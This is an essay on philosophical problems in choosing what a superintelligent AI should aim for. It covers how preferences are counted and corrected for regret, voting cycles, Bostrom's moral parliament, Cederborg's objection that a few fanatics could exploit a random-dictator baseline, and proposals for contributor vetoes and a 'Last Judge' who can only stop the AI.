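In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) considers someone who calmly agrees to torture in return for a later reward. During the torture they will regret having agreed, and afterwards they may forget how bad it was. He thinks there is no impartial standpoint from which to judge such a bargain, and he sides with the person in agony. He explores a rule under which later happiness can make up for suffering only if the person would agree to continue at every moment of the suffering. Under this rule, the bargain was a bad one if at any moment they would have given up everything to make the pain stop.

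The rule helps Tomasik answer the familiar objection that if later happiness can make up for a sore finger but not for torture, then somewhere between them a tiny increase in pain must make an enormous moral difference. He can put the line where the sufferer would choose to stop, which will vary from person to person.

But the rule gives a lot of weight to a single moment. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp argues that it is reasonable to believe, though he doesn't claim to prove, that no amount of good could make up for an hour of severe torture. He then considers an objection in which the hour is split into 3,600 seconds spread across a very long and happy life. Preferring death to that life looks like a clear mistake, but under Tomasik's rule, any one of those seconds could be enough to rule out the whole life if the pain were bad enough.

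The rule could also forbid hard projects that people are glad to have completed, though fewer than it might seem. A runner who shouts at the twentieth mile that she can't bear it is free to sit down, so if she keeps running, she is still agreeing to continue. But someone going through heroin withdrawal in a locked clinic would stop it if he could, and a year later he may be very grateful that he couldn't. Tomasik could still accept the treatment if it prevented worse suffering from the addiction.

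An explorer stranded on the ice is a harder case. At the worst point she would have given up everything to be home, but afterwards she considers the expedition the best thing she ever did. Under the rule, she should never have gone. She may be misremembering the pain, as the students did. But she also got something from the expedition that they didn't get from the cold water, and she can value it accurately even if her memory of the pain has faded.

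But people aren't always glad afterwards. Tomasik mentions Dax Cowart, who suffered so badly that even in retrospect he wished he had been killed. Cowart was severely burned in a gas explosion in Texas in 1973, and doctors treated him for months while he demanded that they stop. He later became a lawyer, but still argued that they should have respected his refusal. His later success does not show that he was wrong to ask them to stop.

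Elliot Olds suggested to Tomasik a variation in which the sufferer can continue, stop existing, or be reset to the moment before they agreed, with no memory of the pain. After a reset they would agree again, so they would get immediate relief without rejecting the bargain. If they preferred the reset to not existing, we could say they still endorsed the bargain even in agony. Tomasik expects he would choose not to exist, because he wouldn't want the agony to happen again.

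Tomasik also admits that the opposite rule is possible. Someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future suffering to prolong the bliss slightly, and the rule would treat their approval at that moment as decisive. He rejects this rule only because it doesn't fit his moral feelings. A better reason is that the person in bliss is agreeing to pain that a later self will feel, while the person in agony already feels the pain they refuse.

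### Childbirth, cold water and the lake under the four tests

The disappointment test counts against the lake if we treat having no experience as zero. It also counts against Freud's refusal of drugs, since he would have felt better on them, and against the longer cold-water trial. To apply it to childbirth, we have to weigh the pain against any later satisfaction.

Freud chose well by the aim test because he wanted to think clearly, and the students chose badly if they wanted less discomfort. Choosing the lake makes sense for someone whose only aim is to go on existing. The man who doesn't care about future pain on Tuesdays passes the informed-choice test, even though his choice is absurd. The students fail it if seeing the records would have changed their minds. To apply this test to the lake, we would have to decide whether knowing the facts includes knowing what the burning feels like.

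The regret test can't settle these cases until someone specifies when to measure regret and why to trust the person's judgment at that time. A woman may regret her plan during labour and regret abandoning it a month later. In the cold-water experiment, only the pain mattered, so the best judge was the student with his hand in the water. Freud could feel the pain and value his thinking at the same time, which is a good reason to trust him. A woman in labour knows best what the pain is like, but afterwards she may be better able to judge what it was worth to her, so neither time is clearly the right one. The suffering in the lake never ends, so nobody can judge it afterwards. Someone who accepts the lake expecting to beg for death would need to explain why their preference on the shore should count for more than the one they will have forever.

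## One outcome for everyone: counting votes for pleasure, nothingness and pain

Someone who walks into the lake of lava decides only for their own later self, but when a group has to share one future, people also decide for each other. As an invented example, suppose 100 people must vote for pleasure (a pill like Arneson's for everybody), nothingness (a painless death for everybody) or pain (endless suffering for everybody, with their minds and attachments intact). Nothingness gets 45 votes, pleasure 40 and pain 15.

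An AI predicts that half of the voters would regret their votes if they knew more and had thought for longer. The regretted votes are 20 of the votes for nothingness, 18 of those for pleasure and 12 of those for pain. The AI could drop these votes or replace each with the vote the person would have wanted to cast. Suppose the 18 who chose pleasure would switch to nothingness, and the other 32 would switch to pleasure.

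| | Nothingness | Pleasure | Pain | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Votes as cast | 45 | 40 | 15 | Nothingness |
| Regretted votes dropped | 25 | 22 | 3 | Nothingness |
| Regretted votes replaced | 43 | 54 | 3 | Pleasure |

Both methods refuse to act on regretted preferences, but under one everybody dies and under the other everybody takes the pill.

### Dropping a vote and correcting it

Correcting a vote respects more of what the person wants than dropping it does. Dropping the votes leaves fifty people without a say in a future they will all have to share. Fred was wrong to ask for box A, but a friend who ignored him would not have got him the diamond he wanted.

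Correcting a vote also requires a harder prediction than dropping it, because the AI must know what the person would have chosen instead, not only that they would be sorry. If six of the people it moved to pleasure would have chosen nothingness, nothingness would win by 49 to 48. Some people also have no corrected vote to count. Nobody can assign either option to the bachelor who would regret both marrying and staying single without making up a preference for him.

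Yudkowsky's procedure mainly corrects people's preferences, though it does leave out Fred's hatred of Steve. It still counts Fred's other wishes, including his hope of becoming someone who hates nobody.

The result also depends on which kind of regret counts. If only regret that people will actually feel counts, the only regretted votes are 12 of the 15 for pain, since nobody regrets death or the pill afterwards. Dropping those 12 leaves nothingness ahead of pleasure by 45 to 40, with 3 for pain, while moving them to pleasure gives it a majority of 52.

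### Coherence and deadlock

The 2004 version of CEV required more than a majority of corrected votes. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on coherence, which increases as more extrapolated volitions agree, and as people feel the shared wish more strongly or base it on a more settled philosophy. Coherence decreases as others disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humankind might therefore cancel a slight, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

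He gives no formula, but a simple one with these features is

$$C = S - kO$$

Here *S* is the total strength of support for an option and *O* is the total strength of opposition to it, both reduced for muddle. Setting *k* above 1 makes it easier to block an option than to create it. Suppose *k* is 2 and all 100 people hold their corrected wishes clearly and with equal strength. Pleasure then scores 54 − 2 × 46 = −38, nothingness scores −71 and pain scores −191. An option needs support from more than two thirds of the voters to score above zero, so the AI blocks all three.

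Yudkowsky accepts that humankind may not want anything, in the relevant sense. He would let the programmers try another reasonable definition of "want", but would allow them only about three attempts, because someone who tries sixteen is probably looking for a result they like. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the first answer to pass inspection would probably be one whose flaws nobody could see.

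Disagreement matters less when it is confined to particular issues. According to Arbital, if people agree that they don't want a machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If the AI found that people didn't agree even about whether they want to be destroyed, the programmers should suspect that their method is flawed.

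But blocking every option is harmless only if the default is acceptable. If the 100 people can go on with their ordinary lives, a deadlock may be the best result available. If they are already in agony, or if somebody else's AI is about to kill them, a deadlock means that the agony continues or the AI kills them.

Yudkowsky had reason to expect agreement, since learning facts and thinking longer should remove some disputes. He also suggests that love adds up across people while hatred cancels out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. The cancelling works for hatreds of similar strength that point in opposite directions, but less well if two hostile groups both despise a third, or if a few people hate everybody and are hardly hated in return.

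An easier way out of the deadlock might be to give each person what they want, so that those who want the pill could take it and the rest could decline. Yudkowsky rejects basing the AI on individual volitions as a starting point. He argues that people who start with a shared procedure can later choose to separate, but people who start separately may have no way to change the rules between them. An infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might not include a wish to become an adult. Separate futures also can't satisfy a wish about what happens to someone else.

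### Majorities, sums and cycles

In an ordinary election, nothingness would win the original vote with 45%. But counting only first choices ignores how people feel about the other two options. Suppose the voters rank them like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | What they care about |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Nothingness | Pain | Pleasure | Ending it all, and if that fails, staying themselves |
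| 40 | Pleasure | Nothingness | Pain | Feeling good, or at least not feeling bad |
| 15 | Pain | Pleasure | Nothingness | Existing as themselves, and if that fails, existing |

Each of these rankings is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Pleasure beats nothingness by 55 to 45, nothingness beats pain by 85 to 15, and pain beats pleasure by 60 to 40. Whichever option the group adopts, a majority would prefer another. Removing pain from the ballot moves its 15 supporters to pleasure, so nothingness loses, even though hardly anyone expected pain to win.

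The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule can't remove every such problem. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow showed that it can't also meet three modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
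- No one person's preferences may always decide the group's.

The theorem still applies if the AI extrapolates people's wishes first, because it still has to combine the improved rankings. Extrapolation can help if it makes the rankings more alike. In the corrected vote, 54 people put pleasure first, so pleasure beats each rival and the circle disappears. If the AI instead drops the regretted votes and the remaining people keep the rankings in the table, pleasure and nothingness tie at 25 each.

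Another way to avoid circles is to measure how strongly people want things. In 1955, John Harsanyi, also an economist, showed where this leads under some further assumptions. Suppose each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles, in the sense used by standard decision theory. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the value of an option *x* to the group must be a weighted sum of its utilities to the members:

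$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x)$$

The theorem does not supply the weights or a common unit for different people's utilities, which was already a problem with Paul's artist and banker selves. Suppose every weight is 1 and everyone gives nothingness 0. The 45 who want nothingness give pleasure −2, the 15 who want pain give it 1, and the 40 who want pleasure give it *u*. The total for pleasure is then

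$$40u - 90 + 15 = 40u - 75$$

If *u* is 1, pleasure's total is −35 and nothingness wins. If *u* is 3, pleasure wins with a total of 45, even though nobody's ranking has changed. Adding utilities can't produce a cycle, because totals can always be ranked, allowing for ties. But it gives more influence to people with larger numbers, and one person whose utility for pain was high enough could outweigh the other 99.

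### Delegates who believe in a lottery

A parliament lets people use their influence on the issues they care about most, without giving unlimited influence to whoever cares most. Bostrom (2009) proposed it in *Moral uncertainty* for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. Someone who gives egoism 90% and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humankind's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would concentrate their influence on that.

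Under ordinary majority voting, delegates with 51% of the votes could ignore everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain in the false belief that a lottery will decide, so that an option with 10% of the votes would have a 10% chance of winning. The parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes, without the delegates ever learning this.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They argue that it encourages compromise, because even a large majority has a reason to make concessions until the imaginary lottery contains no ballot that it would hate to see drawn. They add that a theory doesn't gain influence just because everything is enormously important under it, since it gets no extra delegates for this. They admit that a parliament that decides issues one at a time can go in circles, like the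 100 voters. Settling everything in one vote avoids this but may be hopelessly complicated.

Arbital later adopted the parliament for CEV, with delegates representing people's extrapolated volitions instead of moral theories. In its example, a small minority cares deeply about protecting animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so the minority could use its influence on this one issue and win.

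In bargaining theory, a disagreement point is what each party expects if no deal is made. The parliament's disagreement point is the random-dictator baseline, which gives each party its share of the chance to decide everything alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss the same disagreement point in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord dislike the name "random dictator" because the delegates bargain before the imaginary draw and the winning ballot may be a compromise. But the terms of that compromise depend on what the delegates fear from the draw.

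In a parliament of moral theories, a person can assign zero probability to a theory on which everybody else should suffer. A parliament for humankind represents people instead, so it has to include everyone who exists, even anyone who wants everybody else to suffer.

### A few people who want everyone else to suffer

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows how badly this can go. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem can't come from poor extrapolation. He then imagines a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. The argument has five steps:

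1. The fanatics' delegates believe in the lottery, so they think that voting for the maximum punishment gives it a small chance of happening. Unless somebody offers them a better deal, they will vote for it.
2. They would exchange that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
3. The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery. They would rather accept a large chance of the lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum one.
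4. The heretics' delegates can stop the fanatics' delegates from voting for the maximum punishment only by voting for the lesser one themselves, so most of them agree to do so.
5. The parliament counts the votes. The lesser punishment has the most, so the AI carries it out.

Without a lottery or a deal, the fanatics would have lost overwhelmingly, so the heretics' delegates vote to punish their own people to avoid a risk that never existed.

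The lesser punishment can still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for a quadrillion subjective years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if the AI could devise something far worse.

Teaching the delegates to ignore threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if they had nobody to bargain with.

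Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100 to the people in it. If 1% of people want hell for everybody but themselves, the random-dictator baseline for each of the others is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01$$

Since 0 is better than −0.01, they would accept nothing at all. The 1% could therefore demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell. More generally, if a share *m* of people want this and hell is worth −*h*, the baseline is

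$$B = (1-m) - mh$$

It falls below zero when *m* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*). If *h* is 100, this is 1/101, or slightly less than 1%.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same note that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, "potentially including Eliezer".

The problem can arise even with a small population and a mild hell. A reviewer of Cederborg's post gives the example of five people, one of them a sadist, who have to divide up cake and spanking. If cake is worth 1 and a spanking −*h*, the baseline for each of the other four is 0.8 − 0.2*h*. They would accept getting neither if a spanking were more than four times as bad as cake is good.

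### How far a regret filter helps

Some fanatics would give up their wish on reflection. A man who wants heretics to burn because he thinks a god commands it may be wrong about the god, and others may be like Fred, who would come to abhor his wish to kill. Suppose half of the 1% would repudiate the wish and vote for heaven instead. The baseline for everyone outside the remaining half of a percent becomes

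$$0.995 \times 1 + 0.005 \times (-100) = 0.995 - 0.500 = +0.495$$

They would no longer accept nothingness. Whether the AI drops or corrects regretted votes changed the winner among the 100 voters, but it matters little here. If the AI just drops them, the baseline is about +0.492.

This is a large improvement, but the remaining fanatics could still deprive everyone else of about half the value of heaven. They could also cancel the improvement by wanting a worse hell. If hell is worth −200 instead of −100, the baseline is 0.995 − 1.00 = −0.005, and the others would again accept nothingness.

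A powerful AI could probably devise something much worse than the hell in Yudkowsky's example. If hell were worth −10,000 and the original 1% still wanted it, the baseline would be 0.99 − 100 = −99.01. The other 99% would then accept a guaranteed punishment of −99, which is almost as bad as Yudkowsky's hell.

However few fanatics remain, the baseline would fall below zero if hell were bad enough. In a population of eight billion, one fanatic would be enough if hell were more than about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good. There may be a limit to how bad anything can be for a human being, and the formula assumes that any such limit is too high to matter. But a design for all of humankind should not depend on where that limit lies.

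Filtering out wishes that people would regret can therefore solve the problem only if it removes every fanatic's wish, and it can't remove the wish of someone who would still want others to suffer after a century of informed thought.

Adding up utilities handles him better. In a group of 100 with one fanatic, hell would lower the others' total utility by 9,900 points compared with nothingness, so it would win only if he valued it at more than 9,900. He would have to care almost a hundred times as much about their suffering as each of them does.

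### Ignoring wishes about other people

Cederborg proposes changing which preferences the parliament considers. His potential victim is also called Steve. Under his rule, the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else in the population.

The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates can't vote for it and the heretics don't have to offer them anything to prevent it. The rule would also exclude Fred's wish to kill Steve, even if Fred never came to regret it, because the rule depends on what Steve thinks. Yudkowsky's analysis of that case relied instead on what Fred would later think.

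The rule works less well against well-meaning people. An inquisitor may believe that burning a heretic will save his soul. The person who slips a pill into Arneson's coffee may sincerely want him to be happy. If concern for someone's well-being includes whatever others believe is good for them, all these wishes count. The rule would then not stop the 54 people whose corrected votes are for pleasure from drugging the other 46. Requiring Steve's approval in every case would stop them, but it would also exclude parents' wishes for an infant who can't approve of anything yet.

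Someone must also decide when a preference is about Steve. His neighbours may want him in prison because he attacks them, without his approval or any thought for his welfare. A sensible version of the rule would treat this as a wish about their own safety, but a fanatic who wants Steve punished might try to say that he only wishes to live in a world without heresy. Cederborg presents his rule as a large family of possible designs, and thinks any common-sense reading of its terms would block the punishment. That seems right for torture, but it gives less guidance about prisons and pills.

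Cederborg thinks nearly everyone has a decisive reason to oppose launching any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. Among billions of people, Steve has almost no influence over whether such an AI adopts other people's preferences about him. The exceptions are people who share the fanatics' wishes and people who don't care what kind of AI somebody launches. Cederborg makes the same general claim in the title of his 2025 follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (an alignment target is the goal that developers try to give an AI).

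The reviewer who suggested the cake praised the original post for identifying a specific flaw and a test for finding similar ones, but doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals as tidy as the goals in these models.

In 2004, a questioner told Yudkowsky that individuals should have rights no majority could override. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn of such rights only from people who believe in them, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that the procedure that succeeded the first one would include a bill of rights anyway.

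His argument applies to Cederborg's rule, which is a right the programmers would have to define in advance. Yet a parliament with a random-dictator baseline isn't neutral either, because its programmers choose to let people use the chance of hurting each other as leverage in bargaining. A badly drafted protection might block some good outcomes, and future people might never be able to remove it, but it would still be a smaller mistake than letting 1% of the population take everything.

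### Bargaining from another baseline

The programmers could keep all preferences but change what happens if talks fail, so that the option with the most votes wins, and tell the delegates this. The 1% would then have no reason to expect the punishment they want, so they could not demand anything for giving it up. But, as Cederborg points out, even a narrow majority could then do anything it liked to everyone else, which is what the lottery was meant to prevent.

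They could instead divide the world's resources and let each person use a share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar idea for charity in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, where donors unsure about morality split their money among causes in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend them. Dividing the resources doesn't by itself improve the result in the case of Yudkowsky's 1%. If 99% of the resources make heaven and 1% make hell for everybody else, and each use has effects in proportion to the resources spent, the others again get 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. They now get a small amount of hell for certain instead of a small chance of complete hell. Dividing the resources helps only if people may not use their shares against each other, which again requires a rule like Cederborg's.

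A third baseline is that nothing changes unless everyone would gain. As long as ordinary life can continue, the fanatics could no longer make anyone's life worse than it ordinarily is. But if they hate seeing heretics happy, every improvement in the heretics' lives makes the fanatics worse off, so they can block it. The rule also gives a veto to anyone else who benefits from the present arrangement.

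Any baseline the programmers choose will favour somebody. A commenter on Arbital objects that giving each living person equal weight would sharply reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators. The commenter argues that people with more power now may need more weight if the aim is to give everyone a reason to cooperate. Giving them more weight would also give fanatics with a powerful army more bargaining power.

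### A veto for the people who built it

Arbital also discusses what to do if most people, rather than a few, have terrible wishes. In its "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of humankind would choose a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. This is what they would want on reflection, so they wouldn't regret it. They would also enjoy the power so much that the other 10% couldn't bargain them out of it in a parliament.

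In 2004, Yudkowsky described a version in which 80% of people would vote to let anyone torture minds on their own computers, because the 80% would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility". He would not let the programmers alter CEV to get a better answer, but they could refuse to run it.

Cederborg's rule would not clearly help here, because it protects the people whose preferences the AI consults, and the artificial people don't exist yet. To protect them, the rule would have to cover anyone the AI might create.

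Arbital's own remedy gives a veto to everyone who contributed to the project:

1. The AI works out the coherent extrapolated volition of everybody on Earth.
2. It works out the extrapolated volition of the contributors, weighted by their contributions, which may only approve or reject the first result.
3. If the contributors' volition rejects it, the AI extrapolates everybody again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated volition that would ignore other people's volitions and welfare if it had unchecked power.
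4. The contributors' volition approves or rejects this fallback. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely.

There is some poetic justice in the fallback, because someone who thinks the powerful may ignore everyone else can hardly complain when the project ignores that part of him. The AI also has to disregard any wish to influence the check. Otherwise people might change their answers to get past it, or the contributors might reject a tolerable result because they preferred the fallback.

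The contributors would presumably reject Cederborg's punishments, and the fallback would then remove most of the fanatics. But the contributors are supposed to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow. If half a percent of the population bargained the others down to 0.495, they might let the result pass even though it is worse than it should be. Some fanatics might also remain after the fallback, such as the inquisitor, who would carefully study the heretics' volitions and believe he cared about their welfare while he burned them.

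The check also depends on the contributors. If the selfish majority built the AI, they would approve of their own result. If the contributors reached their verdict through another parliament with a random-dictator baseline, one fanatic among them could make the same demands. The AI would need some other method to combine the contributors' wishes, and it might as well use that method for everyone from the beginning.

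### The vote and the fanatics under the four tests

By the disappointment test, most of the 100 voters should get pleasure however they voted, since the pill would make them happy. The victims' disappointment would count against hell, though a fanatic might be disappointed to see them in heaven. If only actual regret counts, the regret test rules out pain but doesn't settle the choice between pleasure and nothingness. Counting conditional regret identifies the fifty votes that people would take back, but doesn't settle whether to drop or replace them. A fanatic whose hatred survives reflection passes both versions of the regret test.

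The aim test can give different results for people who cast the same vote. Someone who chose nothingness only to end his own suffering doesn't need the other 99 to die, but someone who thinks all human life is a mistake does. Hell for everyone fully achieves the fanatic's aim. Under the informed-choice test, the man who was wrong about his god's commands should give up his demand, but the man with no false beliefs may keep it. All four tests assess one person's choice at a time, so they can show that a wish isn't a mistake without giving anyone else a reason to accept it.

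## Ancestors who would be horrified by their descendants' values

A choice about the whole future can also set people against their descendants. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while others would be appalled that federal law had forced this on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. Some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this.

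In the case of Fred and Steve, a later self is horrified by an earlier one. Here the ancestors are horrified and their descendants are mostly content, so an AI that tried to prevent regret would side with the descendants. But it would also side with descendants who had all taken Arneson's pill, so the descendants' contentment isn't enough to show that the ancestors were wrong.

### Glorious deaths in battle

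Arbital gives a similar example about the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and told it what to pursue, they might have chosen glorious deaths in battle. A programmer today would perhaps choose liberal democratic values, but might want to adjust their definition of those values after some discussion, and would hardly want to be stuck with the first version a million years later.

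Yudkowsky also has an argument against fixed lists that doesn't depend on values changing. Suppose we could write what people care about as a sum, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

A programmer with ten great principles gives the AI only

$$V(x) = V_1(x) + V_2(x) + \dots + V_{10}(x)$$

At best, these are rough copies of the first ten of 245 terms. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy differs from the original, and it will ignore the other 235 terms. If the list includes safety but not liberty, the AI will lock everyone indoors to prevent a few accidents. Yudkowsky admits that human minds don't really run on a formula like this, but the argument depends only on the list leaving something out. The first generation and every later one would regret the list, because nobody could change it.

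A longer list would leave out less, but according to Arbital, even the philosopher William Frankena's list of dozens of things that are good in themselves is probably incomplete. Letting the AI's values drift would be no better, because not every change is an improvement. The Greeks would need a way to recognise moral progress without knowing where it leads. Arbital's answer is to count the changes of mind that extrapolation would cause.

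Extrapolation still starts from what people value now, which may be a poor place to start. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that makes them untrustworthy. A Greek who learned that his love of glory came from such a process might give it up, or he might keep it.

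### Whether the past should have a veto

Programmers who feared a mistake could look at the future their AI predicts before letting it act, and stop it if they were horrified. Yudkowsky asks whether earlier generations should have this veto over later ones. He thinks something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. His guesses include the end of private property, the forced transfer of everyone's mind into a computer, and legal rape. He also expects our descendants to be horrified by us, perhaps for sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages.

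If every great improvement would horrify somebody, horror can't be a sufficient reason to stop, but it can still be some reason, because terrible futures would horrify us too. A visitor from 1800 might be as shocked by the hydrogen bomb as by a mixed marriage, and his shock at the bomb would be reasonable. If people in the future had legalised rape, most of us would take this as strong evidence that something had gone wrong, whatever explanation they gave.

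American values changed between 1800 and 2000 for different reasons. Many Americans in 1800 opposed mixed marriages partly because they had false beliefs about black people, which extrapolation is meant to correct. Other changes owed more to cars, wars and advertising. An American of 1800 who learned all the relevant facts and thought for a century might have dropped his objection to mixed marriages without coming to want everything else about the America of 2000. An AI that extrapolated his volition would therefore not simply aim at whatever his descendants turned out to like.

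The abolitionist who recoils from mixed marriages sees his descendants' values without the education that might have led him to share them. In Yudkowsky's terms, his acceptance of these marriages is probably at medium distance. If he could veto the future as soon as he saw it, he might keep millions of people in slavery to prevent marriages he would eventually have welcomed.

A veto would also require deciding which ancestors count. About one American in six was enslaved in 1800, and few of them would have been horrified by slavery's abolition. CEV applied in 1800 would have included them, because it starts from everyone alive. Arbital leaves out the dead, partly because they can't object, but adds that the living could choose to include them if, under extrapolation, the living would consider this just.

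Yudkowsky leaves room for some vetoes. He expects the first procedure's successor to contain a bill of rights, and it might be one that nobody could ever repeal. Future generations would then be bound by the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive at the start, not by the programmers' reaction to a preview.

### Advice for an enemy

Programmers can't list the mistakes in their own values, since they would already have corrected any they could see. Yudkowsky tries to get around this by imagining unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence, who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building one instead.

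It would be useless for Muslims advising Yudkowsky to tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't do it. He might accept advice that he would also want them to follow. They could tell him to extrapolate his volition instead of trusting his present self. Since he would never extrapolate only Muslims' volitions, they would ask him to include the whole world. They would also want him to extrapolate quite far, because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam eventually. Yudkowsky says he tries to follow this advice.

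Arbital compares such an agreement to one between two physicists. One thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and both would reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they might agree to build an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. This is easiest to agree on before the AI has announced an answer.

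### The Last Judge

A Last Judge might check the predicted outcome, but could only say yes or no to it. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The judge would be chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness.

In Arbital's version, the programmers learn only whether the judge refuses, not why. If they knew what the judge disliked, they could adjust the AI until they got the future they wanted. To prevent this, the judge might even sit in a room with explosives that go off if the judge refuses. Even without the explosives, the judge may be in danger, since a simulated future could contain things that damage the mind of anyone who looks at it.

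A judge who can inspect the result of a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and veto it can prevent a disaster, but may also block a good future. Suppose the ancient Greeks built a CEV. If they looked at the result, they might shut down a good future because it contained no glorious deaths. If they refused on principle to look, a flaw in their work could lead the AI to turn the world into paperclips.

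A rough calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Let a good outcome be worth 1, stopping 0 and a bad outcome −*L*. Let *p* be the chance that the outcome is bad, *d* the chance that the judge stops a bad outcome, and *f* the chance that the judge stops a good one. Having a judge is better on average if

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,f$$

With invented figures of 10% for *p*, 80% for *d* and 50% for *f*, the judge is worth having if *L* is more than about 5.6. So even someone who would reject half of all good futures can be a useful safeguard if the bad ones are bad enough. A Greek who rejected every future without glorious deaths would be no use. He would stop all the good outcomes and let through some of the bad ones, so his city would do better never to switch the AI on.

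The calculation assumes that stopping the project leaves things as they were. Yudkowsky says humankind would be no worse off if the judge said no, but he also expects careless AI projects to kill everyone eventually, and a judge who stops a careful project may leave only the careless ones.

Judges would face hard cases even if they were wiser than the Greeks. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, humankind's extrapolated volition lets infants develop into strange minds that never become human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the philosophers' justifications and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but admits he could be wrong. If the al-Qaeda programmers needed a judge, he would also want many safeguards to keep them from discovering that everyone ends up an atheist, because that might tempt them to meddle.

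Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that such a judge would not make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim for. He writes that nobody has a viable answer, or a reliable way to tell a good aim from one that would be far worse than extinction if achieved. A judge protects people only if the project that succeeds has appointed one and the judge recognises the problem.

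The parliament with the random-dictator baseline is a good example. Like the contributors with their veto, a judge might approve a future in which a few fanatics had bargained away half of everyone else's happiness. Even if the judge rejected it, the programmers would not learn that the baseline was to blame. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg adds that studying targets can reduce the danger even if it doesn't find a good one. He also warns that there may be little time for such study later, even if someone shuts down every competing project.

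### Why an idealised self should decide

A veto lets real people overrule their extrapolated selves. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith asks what authority those selves had to begin with. He criticizes "idealizing subjectivism", the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view had been something like his own best guess, but problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity bothered him.

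All three problems arise for a Greek soldier who wants to know whether glory is worth dying for. To idealise him, somebody must decide which changes would make him wiser, and his views on glory may affect the answer. He may have several idealised selves who disagree, as the academic's did about Oxford and Sweden. And if he waits to discover what he would value, he treats his values as already settled, though they are partly his to decide.

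Carlsmith concludes that, without strong assumptions about how idealisation would turn out, an idealised self can't be the privileged standard people hope for. People can't spend forever trying to approximate their idealised selves, and have to create themselves, often here and now.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He writes that a CEV would have "no moral authority". He also recognizes that people can't simply ask their extrapolated selves for answers, because if asking were the only method they knew, their extrapolated selves would have no other method either.

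But an AI following CEV would set the background rules of the world the American of 1800 lived in, rather than just offer him an opinion, even if he went on disapproving of mixed marriages. So we need a reason for it to follow his extrapolated wishes instead of his actual ones. Yudkowsky's best reason is practical. He thinks literal obedience and rule by the programmers would both be worse. This doesn't require the idealised American to be an authority on anything, but it supports CEV only until somebody finds a better alternative.

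### Living together without a shared goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think it is a mistake to search for a common goal. They regard CEV as perhaps the purest form of the idea that humankind has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. In their view, societies work despite disagreement about basic values because laws, courts and shared norms keep that disagreement under control. They would therefore ask how people can live together rather than what everyone would ultimately want.

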